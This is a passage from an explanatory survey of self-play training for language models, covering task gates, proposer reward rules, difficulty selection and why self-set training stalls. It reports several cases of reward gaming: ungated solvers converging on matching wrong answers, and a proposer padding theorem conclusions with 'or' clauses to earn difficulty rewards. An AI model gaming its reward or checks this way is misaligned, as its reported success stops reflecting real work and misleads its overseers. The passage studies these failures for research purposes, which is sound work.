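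Their comparison covers the direction of single updates, and the run trained on true answers still finished ahead. Results also depend on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models could improve in mathematics and science with noisy or self-generated rewards, while Llama models mostly couldn't. The Llama models quickly learned to answer the training questions correctly, but their reasoning often didn't support their answers. Training a Llama model on written-out reasoning beforehand fixed much of this problem, but at a cold start someone would have to supply that reasoning.

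### Checking the task before rewarding the answer

Most attempts to prevent this kind of collapse have focused on improving the reward. Pu and colleagues point out that self-play can also be checked earlier, at a data gate that controls which of the proposer's tasks enter training. The reward then determines how the model changes in response to its attempts at those tasks. The solver can still be rewarded for a wrong answer to a task that passed the gate, as happened with the even-number program. Even a perfectly accurate reward is of little use on a task with no definite answer.

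The system uses Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, with a 4B Qwen model as both proposer and solver. Its gate, much like Absolute Zero's test for valid tasks, admits a program only if it produces the same output on two runs. With the gate off, the system accepts any response it can read as a task.

The solver's reward is based on either the true output or agreement among sixteen attempts. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts, so harder tasks earn more. The system calculates that rate using either the true output or the output the proposer claimed its program would give.

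The team tested seven combinations on Python tasks and on tasks in a small language the model had not seen in pretraining. This language has 15 operations on whole numbers, such as adding, taking the larger of two numbers, or choosing between two results. Every valid expression in it gives exactly one whole number, so the answer can't depend on how Python displays a value.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Gate | Python accuracy (0.14 before training) | Small-language accuracy (0.53 before training) |
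|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, accuracy rose from 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 with the gate, even when neither reward used the true output, and fell below 0.01 in every run without it. Accuracy also rose with the gate and fell without it on tests of two skills the model hadn't practised, finding an input for a given output and writing code.

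The ungated runs failed for different reasons. When the solver's reward came from agreement, it learned to give matching answers regardless of the program. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0, as in the example with sixteen attempts. When the reward came from the true output, the training pool filled up with programs whose output depended on details such as the order of a set or how a decimal number was displayed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the reward stopped carrying information. That explains why those runs stopped learning, but it doesn't explain as well why they ended so far below their starting accuracy.

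The small language helps separate these explanations because each of its valid expressions has only one answer. The two ungated runs with true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, but accuracy still fell to 0.38 and 0.18 in the two with agreement rewards. Unreliable Python output therefore can't be the whole cause of the collapse under agreement rewards.

The evidence that the gated runs learned the small language is weaker. Pu and colleagues count the ungated run, which scored 0.58, as showing no improvement. The gated run scored 0.60, which on a 150-problem test is only about three more correct answers.

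### A better-informed proposer

In the ungated Python runs with agreement rewards, the model collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the proposer writing cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on one answer, right or wrong. With the gate on, the model reached 0.67 under the same pair of rewards, so using true outputs in the proposer's reward was not harmful by itself.

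The evidence for this explanation is limited. On the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The explanation also seems to conflict with another claim in the paper, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. If that claim is right, cleaner programs should slow the collapse.

### Letting in 5% of the failures

Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky gate, which admitted every task that ran properly and admitted each failed task with a fixed probability. Neither reward used the true output.

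With a 5% leak, accuracy on new Python problems hardly changed, falling from 0.674 with a strict gate to 0.668. On the training tasks, though, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new problems was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak. With the 40% leak, a broader average that included other kinds of problem still stayed slightly above its starting level, so anyone checking only that average would have missed the collapse.

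There was an early warning, but detecting it required true outputs. An agent with only its own agreement scores would have measured a high reward throughout.

In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then leaked at 5%. Accuracy was similar to the strict run's until step 400, but at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the strict run. It is unclear why the same leak should do so much more harm when it starts later. Pu and colleagues seem to have run each setting once, so the difference may be partly chance.

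### The gate is also an outside check

Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters training matters more for stability than how the system rewards it. Their Python results support this for the rewards they tested, but they don't show that a model can improve without outside help. In the run where neither reward used true outputs, a Python executor still checked every proposed task, although it no longer checked the answers. People supplied the executor, the rule that two runs must match, a ten-second time limit and 32 starting tasks.

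That could still be useful, because it is often easier to show that a question has a definite answer than to find the answer. It saved no work in this experiment, because running the program does both.

The gate also can't catch a mistake shared across the solver's answers to a sound task. The even-number program would pass, and sixteen answers of 10 would earn full reward. It isn't known why this didn't ruin the gated runs, but Wilson and colleagues' result suggests an explanation. The model's mistakes on working programs may vary enough to cancel out. Broken programs have no correct answer, so the solver can earn the same reward on all of them by giving a stock answer, and those errors would add up. Neither team tested this explanation.

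### Tasks that no program can check

An agent practising in Celestia could often check its work using the program. If the task is to show a particular eclipse, a script can check the date and the position of the view, but it can't determine whether the picture would look good on a poster. Essays, conversations and research ideas are hard to check for the same reason.

When a task has no answer key, part of it can sometimes be replaced with something checkable. He et al. describe methods that reward a model for predicting the next words of a human text, or for recovering the original text after the model has transformed it. The human text then serves as the answer key. These rewards measure whether the model predicted or preserved what someone wrote, but not whether it writes well.

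For the rest, the agent needs a judge. Replacing an overall score with a list of yes-or-no questions can make judges more dependable, and at least makes their mistakes easier to find. Combining different methods of judging can also help. When Qwen2 72B kept only the mathematics answers that passed three kinds of self-check, its gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. Song and colleagues also found that a more capable judge increases the gap for a given solver. An agent could rely on a more capable model as its judge, as ACuRL's proposer relied on GPT-5, but this isn't an option for the most capable model available.

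People could also focus on the gate, reviewing which tasks are worth attempting, and leave a judge or a vote to check the answers. A language model might even be able to run the gate, since Pu and colleagues' system still worked when a random fifth of the tasks that failed the gate got through. But a model would probably let through the same kind of bad task every time, and Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that errors with a common pattern do far more damage than random ones.

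## Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A task with a definite answer and a reliable check can still be useless for practice if the agent always or never succeeds at it. A useful task is learnable, meaning that practising it would improve the agent. Measuring learnability directly would require training a copy of the agent on each candidate task and checking whether it improved. To save compute, most systems instead have the agent attempt the task several times and use its success rate as a proxy, assuming that an agent that succeeds sometimes can learn to succeed more often.

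### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, built an early system that rewards a proposer for difficulty. It has two versions of the same agent, Alice and Bob. Alice moves around an environment, changes things and stops. Bob then has to undo what Alice did or, if the environment can be reset, repeat it. Their rewards depend on how many steps each of them takes, t_A and t_B, with a scaling constant γ:

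Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

If Bob runs out of time, t_B equals the time that Alice left unused. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and γ is 1. If Bob fails at a task that took Alice 10 steps, t_B is 90 and Alice earns 80. If he fails at a task that took her 30 steps, she earns 40. She earns nothing for a task that Bob finishes as quickly as she did. Alice therefore does best by finding the simplest tasks that Bob can't complete, which is close to what PowerPlay searches for.

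This rule uses time instead of a success rate, and it pays well when Bob fails completely. That would be a bad rule for a proposer that could write impossible tasks. But Alice has to carry out each task before Bob tries it, so when Bob's job is to repeat it, a solution certainly exists. (When Bob's job is to undo it, the environment has to be reversible.)

In one experiment, Bob learned to walk between positions in a hallway 25 positions long. An Alice that moved at random helped at the beginning but held Bob back later, because Bob never practised long trips. A trained Alice set short trips first and longer ones as Bob improved.

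### Learning progress

Developmental robotics, which studies robots that learn by exploring somewhat as children do, suggests a different measure, whether the agent's performance on a task is changing. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, cite robotics work by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others from 2007 and 2013 among their forerunners. They define learning progress as the recent change in the agent's chance of success:

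learning progress = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|

Here p_recent is a running average of the success rate that gives more weight to recent tests, and p_gradual is a smoother version that lags behind it. The function f magnifies differences between low success rates, so a rise from 2% to 6% counts for more than a rise from 92% to 96%. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a task the agent is forgetting also scores highly and gets more practice.

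Learning progress can be a better measure than success rate for choosing tasks. An agent predicting coin tosses will be right about half the time however long it practises, so its success rate makes the task look ideal, even though its learning progress is about zero.

The drawback of using learning progress is that it requires earlier results on the same task. OMNI can retest its agent on the same tasks throughout training, but a proposer like Absolute Zero's writes a new puzzle each time, so it has no earlier success rate to compare with the current one. This is probably the main reason such systems use a single success rate instead.

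### Two ways to reward a proposer

If p is the solver's success rate on a task, Absolute Zero rewards its proposer as follows:

reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that peaks at one half:

reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

It then subtracts a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch, and treats any result below zero as zero. Leaving out that penalty, and taking p as a plain success rate in both, the two rules compare like this over eight attempts:

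| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero's rule | R-Zero's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the proposer the highest reward for the hardest task that the solver ever manages, yet it describes this rule as favouring moderate difficulty. That description fits the proposer's average reward better. With eight attempts at a task with a true success rate of p, the average reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, because the proposer gets nothing if all eight attempts fail. This average is highest, at 0.65, when the true success rate is about 26%. It is 0.50 for a task at 50% and 0.29 for one at 5%. The rule therefore favours moderately hard tasks only because eight attempts often miss a rare success. With 64 attempts, the peak would move down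 to about 6%.

In R-Zero, p is the share of ten answers that match the most common one, not a true success rate, so the proposer can earn a reward even when every answer is wrong. An ambiguous question that the solver reads in two ways equally often would earn the full reward.

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for choosing tasks the solver gets right half the time. They cite a result that the distance between the solver's current behaviour and the best possible behaviour is at least proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's chance of success. This quantity is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, and it is largest when p is one half. The result guarantees that the solver can learn a certain amount from a task at 50%, but because it is only a lower bound, the solver could still learn more from a task at 20%.

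The rule seems to produce questions of the intended difficulty. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of three rounds and graded the solver against GPT-4o's answers. The solver that each set was written for answered 48%, 53% and 45% of the questions correctly. One fixed version of the solver scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third, so the questions also became harder. But the accuracy of the answers that the solver learned from fell from 79% to 63%. Those answers come from a vote among the solver's own attempts, which is least reliable when the attempts are divided.

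It is less clear how much these methods contribute to the results. Training the proposer added only 1.4 points in Absolute Zero. In R-Zero, a 4B model's mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 45.0 with questions from an untrained proposer, and to 49.9 with a trained one. For an 8B model, the untrained proposer accounted for more than two thirds of the gain. Variety also matters, since removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the 4B model's mathematics score by 3.3 points, compared with 1.7 for removing the difficulty filter. In general reasoning the filter mattered more, perhaps because it also removes questions with no clear answer.

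### When a weak agent never succeeds

Absolute Zero's rule pays nothing if the solver fails every time, so a lot depends on whether a few attempts are enough to reveal an occasional success. For a weak agent, they often aren't:

| True success rate | No success in 8 attempts | No success in 16 | No success in 64 | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 299 |
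| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% | 59 |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | almost never | 14 |
| 50% | 0.4% | almost never | almost never | 5 |

A task that the agent completes 5% of the time is good practice, but a test based on a few attempts will make it look impossible about two times in three. Once the agent's success rate reaches 50%, the same test will almost always identify the task as useful. The test therefore discards useful tasks most often at a cold start, when the agent has the fewest of them.

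Systems handle missed tasks differently. ClawLoop discards them. Absolute Zero keeps every valid task in its buffer, whatever its reward, so a missed task can still serve as an example for the proposer. But the proposer earns no reward for a missed task, and if its other proposals earned more on average, training makes it less likely to write tasks of that kind.

The obvious remedy is to make more attempts, but that takes a lot of computing time. ClawLoop already uses more computing time on eight trial attempts per task than on training. More attempts would also shift Absolute Zero's reward towards even harder tasks, as the example with 64 attempts shows.

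Easier variants of a task can produce successes in fewer attempts. Suppose a task in Celestia has three steps, such as finding the date of an eclipse, setting the clock and pointing the view at the sun. If the agent manages each step 37% of the time, it will complete the whole task only about 5% of the time. If it practises one step by itself, the chance of failing all eight attempts falls from 66% to about 2.5%. ACuRL does something similar when it breaks up tasks with success rates below 30%. Practising steps separately requires a way to check each one, and the agent still has to learn to put them together.

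A hint gives the agent part of the solution but leaves the task itself unchanged. If the agent starts with the date already found, its success rate rises to about 14%, and the chance that all eight attempts fail falls to 31%. The hint needn't come from a person, since a proposer that writes a reference solution with each task could reveal the start of that solution. The agent would also have to practise without hints, because the tasks people give it won't include them.

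With partial credit, training can compare attempts even when none succeeds. If each step is worth a third of the points, an attempt that gets the date and the clock right scores higher than one that gets nothing right. But the agent may learn to collect only the easy points. A weak agent can also still score zero repeatedly under a scheme with many small parts, as researchers at Meta found when they tried to write questions about law.

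### Comparing a weak solver with a strong one

If a solver fails every attempt at a task, a more capable solver can help show whether the task is hard or impossible. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse et al., 2026) describes a system in which an agent asks a proposer for a question, gives it to a weak and a strong solver, and has a judge score their answers against a list of weighted criteria. If the scores are unsuitable, the agent tells the proposer what was wrong and asks for another question. In the experiments, the weak solver was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and the strong one had 397 billion. A third model, Kimi-K2.6, directed the process, wrote the questions and judged the answers.

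The team first generated questions from computer science papers. With ordinary prompting, the weak solver averaged 0.677 out of 1 and the strong one 0.696, so the questions hardly distinguished between them. The agent therefore accepted a question only if the strong solver scored at least 0.65, the weak one scored below 0.5, and the gap was at least 0.2. Each accepted question took an average of 6.6 rounds. In 80% of the failed rounds, the question was too easy. The first question was usually a broad one about the paper's main idea, and later ones were about specific algorithm steps or results. On the accepted questions, the weak solver averaged 0.458 and the strong one 0.772.

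Questions based on court opinions and other legal documents had the opposite problem. With ordinary prompting, the weak solver averaged 0.159 and often scored zero on at least four of its five attempts, even though the scoring gave partial credit. The strong solver averaged 0.717, so most of these questions would have passed the test used for computer science. A large gap between the solvers shows that a question is answerable, but the weak solver may still be unable to learn from it.

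For law, Kulikov and colleagues replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that used the pattern of scores to decide whether a question was suitable for training. The weak solver's average rose to 0.283, and the gap narrowed from 0.56 to 0.42. The typical spread of the weak solver's scores on a question, which matters more for group-scored training, rose from 7.9 to 12.6 points out of 100.

They then trained the weak solver on each kind of question. The first two rows show scores on questions from the team's own two sets, and the third shows a separate legal benchmark, with GPT-5 as the grader:

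| Test | Before training | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on selected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, ordinary questions | 0.630 | 0.727 | 0.774 |
| Computer science, selected questions | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| PRBench-Legal | 0.280 | 0.377 | 0.441 |

The legal result is the most convincing, because people outside the team wrote the test and GPT-5 had no part in writing the training questions. The trained 4B model beat the untrained 397B model, which scored 0.404. Since the process made computer science questions harder and legal questions easier, the benefit evidently came from adjusting the difficulty to suit the solver. The advantage was much smaller in a third experiment, on scientific reasoning, where the selected problems raised the score on an outside benchmark by 1.0 point and the ordinary ones raised it by 0.7.

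All these experiments relied on a strong solver about a hundred times larger than the weak one, which is a lot of outside help for an agent at a cold start. Kulikov and colleagues suggest that both solvers could be the same model, with the strong one given more computing time or extra information. This is plausible, since a proposer that writes questions from a document could let only one solver read it. But the strong solver would then lose much of its advantage on tasks that the model can't do even with help.

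### A robot that practises what it fails at

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the success rate to choose tasks for a robot arm. Robots that practise usually need a person to put everything back after each attempt. The system, FIND, leaves things where they are and looks for another task the robot can try from there. For example, if the robot has just put a cube into a bowl, it can practise taking the cube out.

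GPT-5.6 Terra looks at the scene and identifies the possible tasks. Each of these gets a weight:

weight = max(ε, 1 − p)

Here p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts, and ε is a small number that keeps the robot from dropping a task once it has mastered it. The chance of choosing a task is its weight divided by the total weight of all the tasks possible at that moment. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time at closing the drawer, 50% at stacking cubes and 30% at hanging up a mug, it will choose these tasks 8%, 38% and 54% of the time. The team had the robot attempt every task before training began so that it would have a record to start from.

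Over five runs, the average success rate on eight tasks, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. Without the weights, the robot improved much more slowly. GPT-5.6 Terra also judged the practice attempts by comparing photographs taken before and after each one, and its judgments matched people's on all 100 pairs in a separate test. In one run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours. People had to step in 30 times, usually because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position.

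FIND's formula is almost the same as Absolute Zero's, but it treats complete failure in the opposite way. A task that the robot has failed 20 times in a row gets the highest possible weight. If the list included impossible tasks, the robot would spend most of its time on them. This weighting works here because people wrote the list. Fang and colleagues chose eight tasks in four pairs, with the tasks in each pair undoing each other. They also specified when each task is possible and trained the robot beforehand on 50 human demonstrations of each. The robot decides how to divide its time among these tasks, but it can't add new ones.

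### Learnable but worthless tasks

People wrote FIND's list, and they also made sure that every task on it was worth learning. An agent that chooses tasks by success rate has no such safeguard. It could spend years learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different patterns (an example from Zhang and colleagues), each of exactly the right difficulty. Choosing tasks by learning progress doesn't solve this problem either, because the agent would improve at each pattern.

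OMNI also uses a language model to predict which tasks are interesting. In the main experiment, an agent learned to play Crafter, a simple two-dimensional Minecraft. The researchers classed 15 of the game's tasks, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, as interesting. They added 90 boring variations, such as collecting three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. GPT-3 was given the tasks the agent already did well, along with some examples of how to choose, and predicted which others people would find interesting. The system multiplied the weight of each task predicted to be boring by 0.001, so the agent almost never practised it.

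| Method of choosing tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's opinion | 82 | 14 |

The agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time. Learning progress alone kept the agent away from impossible tasks, and adding GPT-3's assessments steered it away from repetitive ones. Surprisingly, the agent that mostly ignored the repetitive tasks also learned more of them. This makes sense in Crafter, where most tasks depend on a few basic skills, but it might not happen where tasks have less in common.

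In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 wrote new tasks, along with code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two when the system added random tasks and chose among them by learning progress. Most of the random tasks were too hard, so GPT-4's advantage may have come more from judging which tasks were feasible than from judging which were interesting.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second check after a task is written. The proposer can't read the whole archive of earlier tasks at once, so a model compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is different enough to keep. The paper likens this to a researcher searching the literature to see whether an idea is new.

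A system that chooses its practice this way has no human task list, but it still relies on human judgement about what belongs on one. The model learned what is interesting from text that people wrote, and in Crafter it earned credit for agreeing with the researchers about which 15 tasks mattered. The system may also neglect skills that are useful to an agent but that people rarely write about, perhaps because they find them too easy or too dull to mention.

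Zhang and colleagues deliberately rely on human taste. Earlier attempts to define interest with a formula, such as a reward for novelty, tended to produce endless trivial variations. Human taste is also a reasonable place to start if the agent is supposed to become useful to people. The more practical worry is that a model's judgment of what is interesting will stop being a good guide once a proposer trains to satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues expect this, and suggest that people keep correcting the model by rating its choices as often as necessary.

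## Why self-set training stalls, and what restarts it

An agent that finds tasks of the right difficulty can begin to improve, but the improvement often ends after a few rounds. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen model for five rounds with R-Zero, a method in which a model learns from votes among its own answers. The model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9. An 8B model kept more of its gains, rising from 49.2 to 54.7 and ending at 53.1.

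Wrong votes can cause a decline like this, but training can also stall when the answers are right, because the agent has nothing left to learn from the tasks.

### The information objection

The simplest explanation is that a model can't learn anything new from itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, put this as an inequality. Let X be whatever the model is supposed to learn, and Pₜ its weights after round t. If the model writes its own training data and gets no other information about X, then

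I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

where I measures how much the weights reveal about X. This follows from a standard theorem, the data processing inequality. Processing can lose information about the world but can't add any, just as enlarging a photograph doesn't show anything the camera missed.

The objection is decisive for facts about the world. If a new version of Celestia moves a menu item, a model can't learn this from its own questions and answers. It has to open the program or read about the change, and the inequality no longer applies once information comes in from outside.

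The same argument leads to a false conclusion in mathematics. The rules of arithmetic determine the answer to every multiplication, so the argument implies that someone who knew the rules would gain nothing from years of practice. It fails because, under the inequality, an answer counts as known if the weights determine it, however long it would take to work out.

### Learnable information

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) reply that real learners have limited computation. Multiplying 97 by 103 to get 9,991 takes a few seconds. Finding the two factors from 9,991 takes longer, since someone who tries each prime in turn will fail 24 times before reaching 97.

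A proposer can generate as many factoring problems as it likes, with answers, by multiplying pairs of primes. The solver then practises the slower task of recovering the primes. It may eventually notice that 9,991 = 100² − 3² = (100 − 3)(100 + 3), and that the same trick often works when two factors are close together. The practice adds no information in the usual sense, because each product already determines its factors, but the solver can now factor numbers it couldn't factor before.

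Liu and colleagues call what a solver can gain in this way "learnable information". They define it with a measure called epiplexity, which Marc Finzi and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. Take some training data X, and consider every model P within a limit C on its size and a limit T on its computation. Then choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data:

P* = arg min { |P| + E[log 1/P(X)] }

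Here |P| is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the other term is the average number of extra bits needed to write down the data using the model's predictions. The learnable information is |P*|, the length of the best model. The remaining extra bits are what still looks random to this learner.

A million coin tosses contain almost no learnable information, because no model can compress them and so the best model is trivial. The equation 2 + 2 = 4 repeated a million times also contains almost none, because a very short model predicts it perfectly. Factoring problems like the one above contain more, since including the trick makes a model longer but saves bits on many problems. But if the primes have hundreds of digits, a small model can't find the factors, and it can predict the answers no better than coin tosses. So the amount of learnable information depends on the learner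 as well as the data.

Liu and colleagues support the argument with a result about one-way permutations, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If Y = f(X) for such a function and a random n-bit input X, then

H(X|Y) − H(Y|X) ≥ c log n

where H is the uncertainty left for a learner with limited computation and c is a positive constant. With unlimited computation, both uncertainties would be zero. The result establishes that one direction can be harder than the other, but not that practice helps, because by assumption no feasible learner can reverse the function. Useful practice needs a hard direction with patterns that the solver can find.

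Even then, a model of fixed size can extract only so much from its own weights and the rules of a task, and Liu and colleagues accept that a loop without outside input will eventually run out of new things to learn. They also estimated learnable information during self-play on Absolute Zero's Python tasks and found that it fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily. These experiments were small and used a new measure. Liu and colleagues also point out that data can contain plenty of learnable structure that doesn't help with the task at hand.

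### Different wording, same skill

R-Zero penalizes similar questions, but it compares only their wording, and only within one batch. Suppose one question is about a farm with chickens and rabbits that have 20 heads and 56 legs in total, and another is about a car park with motorcycles and cars, 20 vehicles with 56 wheels in total. The questions share few words, but the solution to both is 12 of the first kind and 8 of the second.

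Li and colleagues found that this kind of repetition increased during R-Zero's training even as the penalty for repetition fell. At first, GPT-4o judged 71% of new questions equivalent to an earlier one, and this later rose to 84%.

Their system, R-Diverse, has a coding model translate each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, which would make the farm and the car park look nearly identical. Another model turns the programs into lists of numbers for comparison. The proposer loses reward if a new question is too close to any earlier one, or to the earlier questions on average. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, to keep it from forgetting what it has learned.

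With R-Diverse, scores rose in all five rounds, to 52.6 for the 4B model and 56.5 for the 8B model. The 4B model could therefore improve beyond R-Zero's peak of 49.1 through practice it set itself. It reached only 49.6 without the memory of earlier questions and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. The method is harder to apply to tasks that don't translate into code, such as writing essays.

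### A proposer that stops varying

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that an R-Zero proposer narrows mostly between the first and second rounds. With 4B models, the average agreement among the solver's answers to new questions rose from 50% to 86%, which meant that many of the questions had become too easy to be usable. The estimated number of distinct kinds of question and the learnable information levelled off just as early.

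Two common measures of diversity showed no sign of this. The overlap in wording between questions and the share of questions that differed from all earlier ones both stayed flat throughout, so someone watching only those measures would have had no reason to intervene.

The proposed remedy is to block a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary before each batch, apart from the symbols it needs to format a question. A proposer that keeps producing questions about chickens may then be unable to write "chickens". Because the blocked words change with each batch, it can't rely on the same substitute every time either.

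With 8B models, ordinary R-Zero training raised the solver's average score only from 38.9 to 39.4, while training with 25% of the vocabulary blocked raised it to 43.8. With 4B models, blocking 15% added one point, but blocking 25% lowered the score by nearly two. Blocking also lowered the score by 1.4 points when an 8B proposer wrote questions for a 4B solver. The method needs no extra model, but somebody has to find a setting that suits the models in use.

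To test the questions separately from the process that produced them, Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8B runs, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on them. It scored 41.3 with the more varied questions and 38.2 with the ordinary ones, so the variety itself seems to have helped. But only 20% to 31% of the questions passed the check, and the share of the proposer's answers that were correct fell during training with or without blocking.

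### Training on after the learning has ended

Five rounds may be too few to tell whether a remedy prevents a decline or only delays it. Wang and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen model for 15 rounds with each of six methods and tested it on a standard set of math problems. SPIN, one of the six, trains a model to tell human-written answers from its own. The basic loop has no special method for selecting questions or shaping rewards.

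| Method | Best accuracy (round) | Accuracy after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 43.0 (4) | 28.9 |
| STaR | 45.4 (9) | 36.4 |
| SPIN | 47.6 (7) | 37.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 (9) | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 48.7 (9) | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse | 49.9 (8) | 45.5 |

R-Diverse had the highest peak and final score but still lost more than four points, so its memory seems to have delayed the decline without preventing it. R-Zero peaked much later here than in Li and colleagues' experiment, presumably because the two teams set up their rounds and tests differently. The number of rounds before a decline therefore probably depends on the setup as well as the method.

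Wang and colleagues also collected eight solutions to each of 500 problems at several points in the basic loop's training. Between round 4 and round 15, the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. The average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4, so the model was losing correct methods as well as making more mistakes.

Their explanation is that the new training data eventually looks like the previous round's data. Each update then makes the model's most likely solutions even more likely, and less common correct solutions disappear. This can happen even with a reliable check. The basic loop scored answers against the true ones, yet it declined the most. (Those true answers came from outside, so the information inequality doesn't strictly apply to this run.)

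To detect the problem early, Wang and colleagues train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then measure how well it predicts those of the next:

Cₜ = L(Dₜ) − L(Dₜ₋₁)

Dₜ is the data from round t, and L is the small model's average prediction error per token after training on Dₜ₋₁. A value near zero suggests that the new round adds little to the last one. Wang and colleagues call this "learnable information gain", but it measures something different from Liu and colleagues' quantity. If the proposer wrote random characters, Cₜ would rise because they are hard to predict, even though they contain nothing to learn.

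In all six runs, Cₜ fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once Cₜ had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3, compared with 39.0 after all 15 rounds and 47.2 at the peaks. Using accuracy on a separate test set to decide when to stop gave 47.0, but this requires questions with known answers.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Stopping training preserves the gains but adds none, and a proposer that keeps producing new solvable tasks may not add any either. Chen and Li (2026) show this for theorems in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They imagine a network that links two theorems if every prover has about the same chance of proving both. If the network is well enough connected, and training generalises as they assume, the number of theorems a prover can prove grows exponentially. But many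 of these could be ever longer exercises in arithmetic, so Chen and Li also count the unproved theorems within a few links of the proved ones. If two provers have each proved six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over two areas will have more unproved theorems nearby.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried to keep a proposer on useful theorems during a much longer run of about 200 rounds and more than six billion tokens. The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean, which came from existing mathematics problems at levels from grade school to university. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. One is the solver, one is the proposer, and the third, called the Guide, scores the proposer's theorems. Each round works as follows:

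1. For each target theorem that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier.
2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward that depends on the difficulty of its theorems and on the Guide's scores.

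If the solver proves a new theorem in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward before rescaling is

reward = (1 − s) × Guide score

The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide rates how relevant the theorem is to its target, from 0 to 5, and how complicated its conclusion is, from 0 to 4. It also records whether the theorem has unnecessary assumptions, as 0 or 1. The three ratings combine as follows:

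Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets zero. A theorem with a relevance of 4, a single clear conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions has a Guide score of 7. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 7, or 5.25. A theorem of equal relevance and difficulty gets zero if its conclusion joins several unrelated alternatives.

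Bailey and colleagues penalised such conclusions because the proposer learns to write them when difficulty alone determines its reward. In a run without the Guide, nearly 100% of the proposer's theorems eventually had an "or" in the conclusion, compared with less than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also became almost ten times as long as those of the targets. Writing them this way probably earns a higher reward because "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so the proposer can add clauses that make a theorem more confusing without making it impossible to prove.

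Without the Guide, the solver had more theorems to train on but proved fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that it would level off at 65.5% of the targets, compared with 67.1% with the Guide. This 1.6-point gap is small, given that they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

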